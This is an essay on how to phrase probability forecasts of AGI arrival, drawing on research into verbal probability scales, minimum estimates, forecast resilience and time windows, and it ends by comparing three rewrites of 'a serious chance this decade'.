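If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The measure penalises precise answers, so a reader who takes "likely" (officially 55–80%) to mean 60–70% scores only 40%, although the whole answer is inside the official range. When other researchers later reanalysed the data without this penalty, scores rose in every format, but brackets helped just as before.

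The gap is even wider, at 82% against 40%, on the simpler measure of whether the best estimate falls inside the official range. Much of the gap probably comes from the scales. The Illinois volunteers' median for "very likely" was 86%, which is inside the US range (80–95%) but outside the IPCC's (over 90%). The IPCC's ranges also overlap, and some give only one endpoint. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers came closer to the intended meaning when they saw "0–33%" instead of "<33%".

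The two studies differ mainly in how well people did without numbers in the sentence. Both found that printing the range there helped. Compared with giving people a table, it added 13 points in the 2014 survey and 18 in the Australian-led one.

Neither team tested numbers without words, but a later experiment with 1,202 people from Canada and the US did. Everyone first saw NATO's probability scale, then read an analyst's forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or, in some versions, die. The forecast used a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), a range (60–90% or 10–40%), or both. People who saw only the word did worst. Their median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%, and about one in ten of them gave 50% as their lowest, best and highest estimate, perhaps because they couldn't turn the word into a number. The groups who saw a range did much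 better, and adding the word to it made no significant difference on any of three measures of agreement.

In a study of how to describe the side effects of a cancer treatment, people overestimated the risks far more when they read a word such as "common" beside "up to 1 in 10" than when they read the number alone. "A serious chance (30%)" might also lead readers to overestimate the probability, though nobody has tested this.

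A writer may still want to include the word, to show that 30% is a reason to act. If so, the number should probably come first. Teigen reports that people tend to use "possible" for extreme outcomes even when they have a numerical definition of the word, and that other researchers therefore recommend starting with the number. For example, a writer could say "a 30% chance, which we think is serious."

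An AI safety organisation can also be more precise than an official scale allows. The range in "likely (60–90%)" defines the word and doesn't show the forecaster's own estimate. Budescu has recommended letting IPCC authors print a narrower range when the evidence supports one. An organisation with no scale to follow can print its own estimate.

### "At least 10%"

Writers who don't want to commit to a single number sometimes give a minimum. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, did this when Open Philanthropy was about to make the risks of AI a major priority. He saw a "nontrivial likelihood" of transformative AI within 20 years, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. "Nontrivial" could mean almost anything above zero, but he explained it with two figures:

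- He believed that the probability was at least 10%, and was fairly but not highly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would agree.
- He was highly confident that such an investigation would put the probability at 1% or more.

The 1% and 10% figures are both minimums, held with different degrees of confidence, and neither is a best estimate. A hasty reader could mistake them for a range.

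They leave a lot of room. Suppose "fairly confident" means 75% and "highly confident" means 95%. A consistent forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the estimates that the investigation might produce, weighted by how likely each one is. At most, that average is

0.75 × 100% + 0.20 × 10% + 0.05 × 1% ≈ 77%

So on these assumptions the statement would fit any probability from 10% to 77%.

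A minimum of 10% was enough for the decision Karnofsky was explaining. He wrote that AI would probably have been a focus area without this view, but that the view was important for giving it such a high priority. The minimum is also clearer than "high enough to act on" because readers can see roughly where the threshold is. The same post also mentions a "serious possibility" that AI could cause a change on this scale, but it gives no figure or date there, so readers can only guess whether the 10% applies.

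Readers may assume that the true number is only slightly above a stated minimum. Carcassi and Szymanik (2022), in *Heavy Tails and the Shape of Modified Numerals*, discuss experiments in which people read, for example, that "more than 100" people had attended a meeting, and guessed the true number. For stated numbers up to about 200, the median guess was ten higher, and guesses tended to stop at the next round number. After "more than 120", "more than 130" or "more than 140", people mostly guessed no higher than 150. One explanation is that listeners consider what else the speaker could have said. Someone who knew that 2,300 people had come would say "more than 2,000", so a listener who hears "more than 1,000" assumes a smaller crowd.

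These experiments were about counts. If people treat percentages the same way, they will take "at least 10%" to mean between 10% and 20%. A writer whose best estimate is 30% would then understate it by at least ten points, so this would be one of the few common wordings likely to make AGI sound less imminent than the writer believes.

The phrase "at least 10%" may still leave readers thinking about AI's arrival. In a study Teigen describes, people explained why a glacier had an "over 30%" or "under 50%" chance of shrinking to half its size. They mostly gave reasons for melting when the wording was "over", and reasons the melting might slow when it was "under". Readers can also take such wording as a sign that the forecaster's estimate is rising. "At least 10%" could therefore sound urgent even to someone who takes it to mean 12%.

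### False precision and changing estimates

The objection about false precision, raised earlier in defence of "plausible", is one reason forecasters hold back, according to *Communicating Uncertainty*.

Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues that vague wording is a poor way to admit doubt because it hides the estimate and still doesn't tell readers how doubtful the writer is. Lewis prefers giving the exact estimate along with its *resilience*, meaning how well it would stand up to more thought or evidence. One example is a best guess of 0.37 that might double or halve after another hour's thinking.

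Lewis cites research in which even mediocre forecasters became less accurate when their forecasts were rounded into seven bands. Typical forecasters lost only about 1% of their accuracy score, but Lewis points out that errors carry forward. If someone rounds a 12% risk of famine to 10%, every later calculation that uses the figure is out by a sixth.

A reader of Lewis's post objected that a man in a pub who hears "a 12.4% chance of famine" will think he is talking to an expert because the number is so exact. This is a good reason not to publish decimals, but a much weaker reason to avoid "about 30%", which doesn't imply the same precision. On a public web page, rounding to the nearest five or ten points loses little information compared with replacing the number with "a serious chance".

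Organisations can get used to putting numbers beside probability words. A Canadian intelligence unit did so for eight years, using numbers out of ten, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle and colleagues, its staff resisted numbers at first, especially percentages, because readers might think these had been calculated scientifically. The staff later got used to the numbers, which also drew more attention to the analysts' judgements. "Three chances in ten" may suit a charity with the same worry better than "30%".

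A writer's forecast can change while the page still says "plausible", and a number beside the word would show readers the change. Some writers avoid numbers because they expect to revise them, and journalists may report each revision as a change of mind, as they did with *AI 2027*.

Stating how resilient an estimate is prepares readers for revisions. A forecaster could write, "30% by the end of 2030, but by next summer I could easily be at 20% or 40%." The possible upward and downward revisions have to balance on average, because a forecaster who expects to end up at 40% should already say 40%. Karnofsky's two minimums give a similar sense of how firm the forecast is, but leave out the central estimate that Lewis would include.

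Teigen notes that readers often treat all the values in a range as equally likely, which is a reason not to shorten all this to "20–40%". The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* also describes experiments in which people found a range more useful than a single figure when the probability was high, but less useful when it was low. The researchers couldn't explain why, so this is a weak reason to prefer a single figure such as "about 30%".

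### When the date falls off

A number can mislead when someone quotes it without its time window. The invented forecast gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and an 80% chance by the end of 2050. "They think there's a 30% chance of AGI" could sound like doubt that AGI will ever be built.

Writers can fix this by putting an end date, rather than a length of time, in the same phrase as the number. Karnofsky's "next 20 years" runs from May 2016 to May 2036. Someone who repeated the phrase in December 2026 without its original date would move the deadline to 2046. People may still shorten the quotation, but they can shorten "a serious chance this decade" just as easily, and then readers have neither the date nor the number.

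Expert surveys often define the event and the time period that a probability covers. *Communicating Uncertainty* reproduces one that asked for the probability that the H5N1 flu virus would become an efficient human-to-human transmitter "some time during the next 3 years". The survey defined efficient transmission as spread through at least two generations of human cases.

### A sentence for people who don't like statistics

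Ord suggested saying that forecasters "can't rule out" arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. The reader who had asked for help had tried saying that AI "could well" bring disaster between 2030 and 2040, but felt this sounded pathetically vague. The reader thought Ord's wording would work for policymakers, but less well for friends.

Its main advantage is that it gives two dates and makes a claim of different strength about each, so nobody can come away with a single year. But the first half is very weak, because "can't rule out" is true of both a 2% chance and a 60% chance. Teigen mentions it among the phrases that an intelligence specialist judged too indeterminate to be useful. "Probably" is clearer but may be too strong. Kucharski's respondents gave "probable" an average of 71%, while the invented forecast gives AGI about a 59% chance of arriving before 2040.

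Simple odds would fix both problems. The invented forecaster could say that AGI has a one-in-five chance of arriving before 2030 and about a three-in-five chance of arriving before 2040. This takes no more words than Ord's version, and readers need no more statistics to understand it than they would to bet on a horse.

Words are not clearly easier than percentages for people who struggle with numbers, at least when the words come from an official scale, and these people may do badly with both. Among Wintle and colleagues' participants who had access to the definitions, the more numerate gave answers closer to the official meanings, though the correlation was moderate (0.25). Less numerate people also did worse in the experiment with the NATO scale.

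Another participant in the discussion with Ord proposed giving three percentiles: the 25th, the median and the 75th. American universities publish the middle half of their students' SAT scores, and teenagers and their parents seem able to handle those figures. For the invented forecast, with the probability spread evenly within each period, the three dates are 2030, 2034 and 2048. But the person who had asked the question thought over 90% of people would find three numbers even more confusing than two.

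The comparison with SAT scores is also flawed. Half of the many students a university admits have scores in the published range, but AGI will arrive at most once, and this forecast gives a 50% chance that it won't arrive between the first date and the last. Readers who treat every year in the range as equally likely will also expect AGI too late within that range, because half of the probability between the outer dates falls in the first four and a half years. Writing "a one-in-four chance by mid-2030, an even chance by the end of 2034 and a three-in-four chance by early 2048" avoids these mistakes but makes the sentence longer.

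### Three ways to rewrite "a serious chance this decade"

The invented forecaster could replace the phrase with any of these:

- *Words only:* "AGI will probably not arrive by the end of 2030, but the chance is high enough to prepare for."
- *One number and its resilience:* "We think there is about a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, though new evidence could easily move that to 20% or 40% within months."
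- *Several dates:* "We give AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2034 and 80% by the end of 2050."

All three fix the end date. They differ in what else a reader can learn:

| Version | Chance by the end of 2030 | Later dates | How firm the estimate is | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A serious chance this decade" | Unclear, perhaps above 50% | Nothing | Nothing | The writer expects AGI by 2030 |
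| Words only | Below 50% | Nothing | Nothing | The writer isn't worried |
| One number and its resilience | About 30% | Nothing | Could soon be 20% or 40% | 2030 is the expected date |
| Several dates | 30% | 50% by 2034, 80% by 2050 | Nothing | 2034 is the predicted date |

The words-only version may convey the probability surprisingly well. Kent's scale put "probably not" at 30%, and if readers treat it as the mirror image of "probable", Kucharski's figures imply 29%. But the sentence first draws attention to AGI not arriving, and Juanchich and colleagues suggest that such negative wording can make people doubt the evidence behind a forecast. The second half of the sentence should help with that, though people quoting it might leave that half out.

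Giving one number with its resilience suits a donor who wants to know how much the charity's view could change before next year's gift, but it doesn't help much with long plans. A student about to start a four-year doctorate can learn from it that AGI probably won't arrive before graduation, but not what to expect afterwards. The version with several dates also gives an even chance of at least four more years without AGI after graduation, which could make the doctorate look worthwhile.

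Each version also needs the date of the estimate and a definition of AGI nearby. Those won't fit in a headline or an email subject line, where writers are most tempted to use a phrase like "a serious chance this decade". The number itself will fit, since "a 30% chance by end-2030" is four characters shorter than that phrase.
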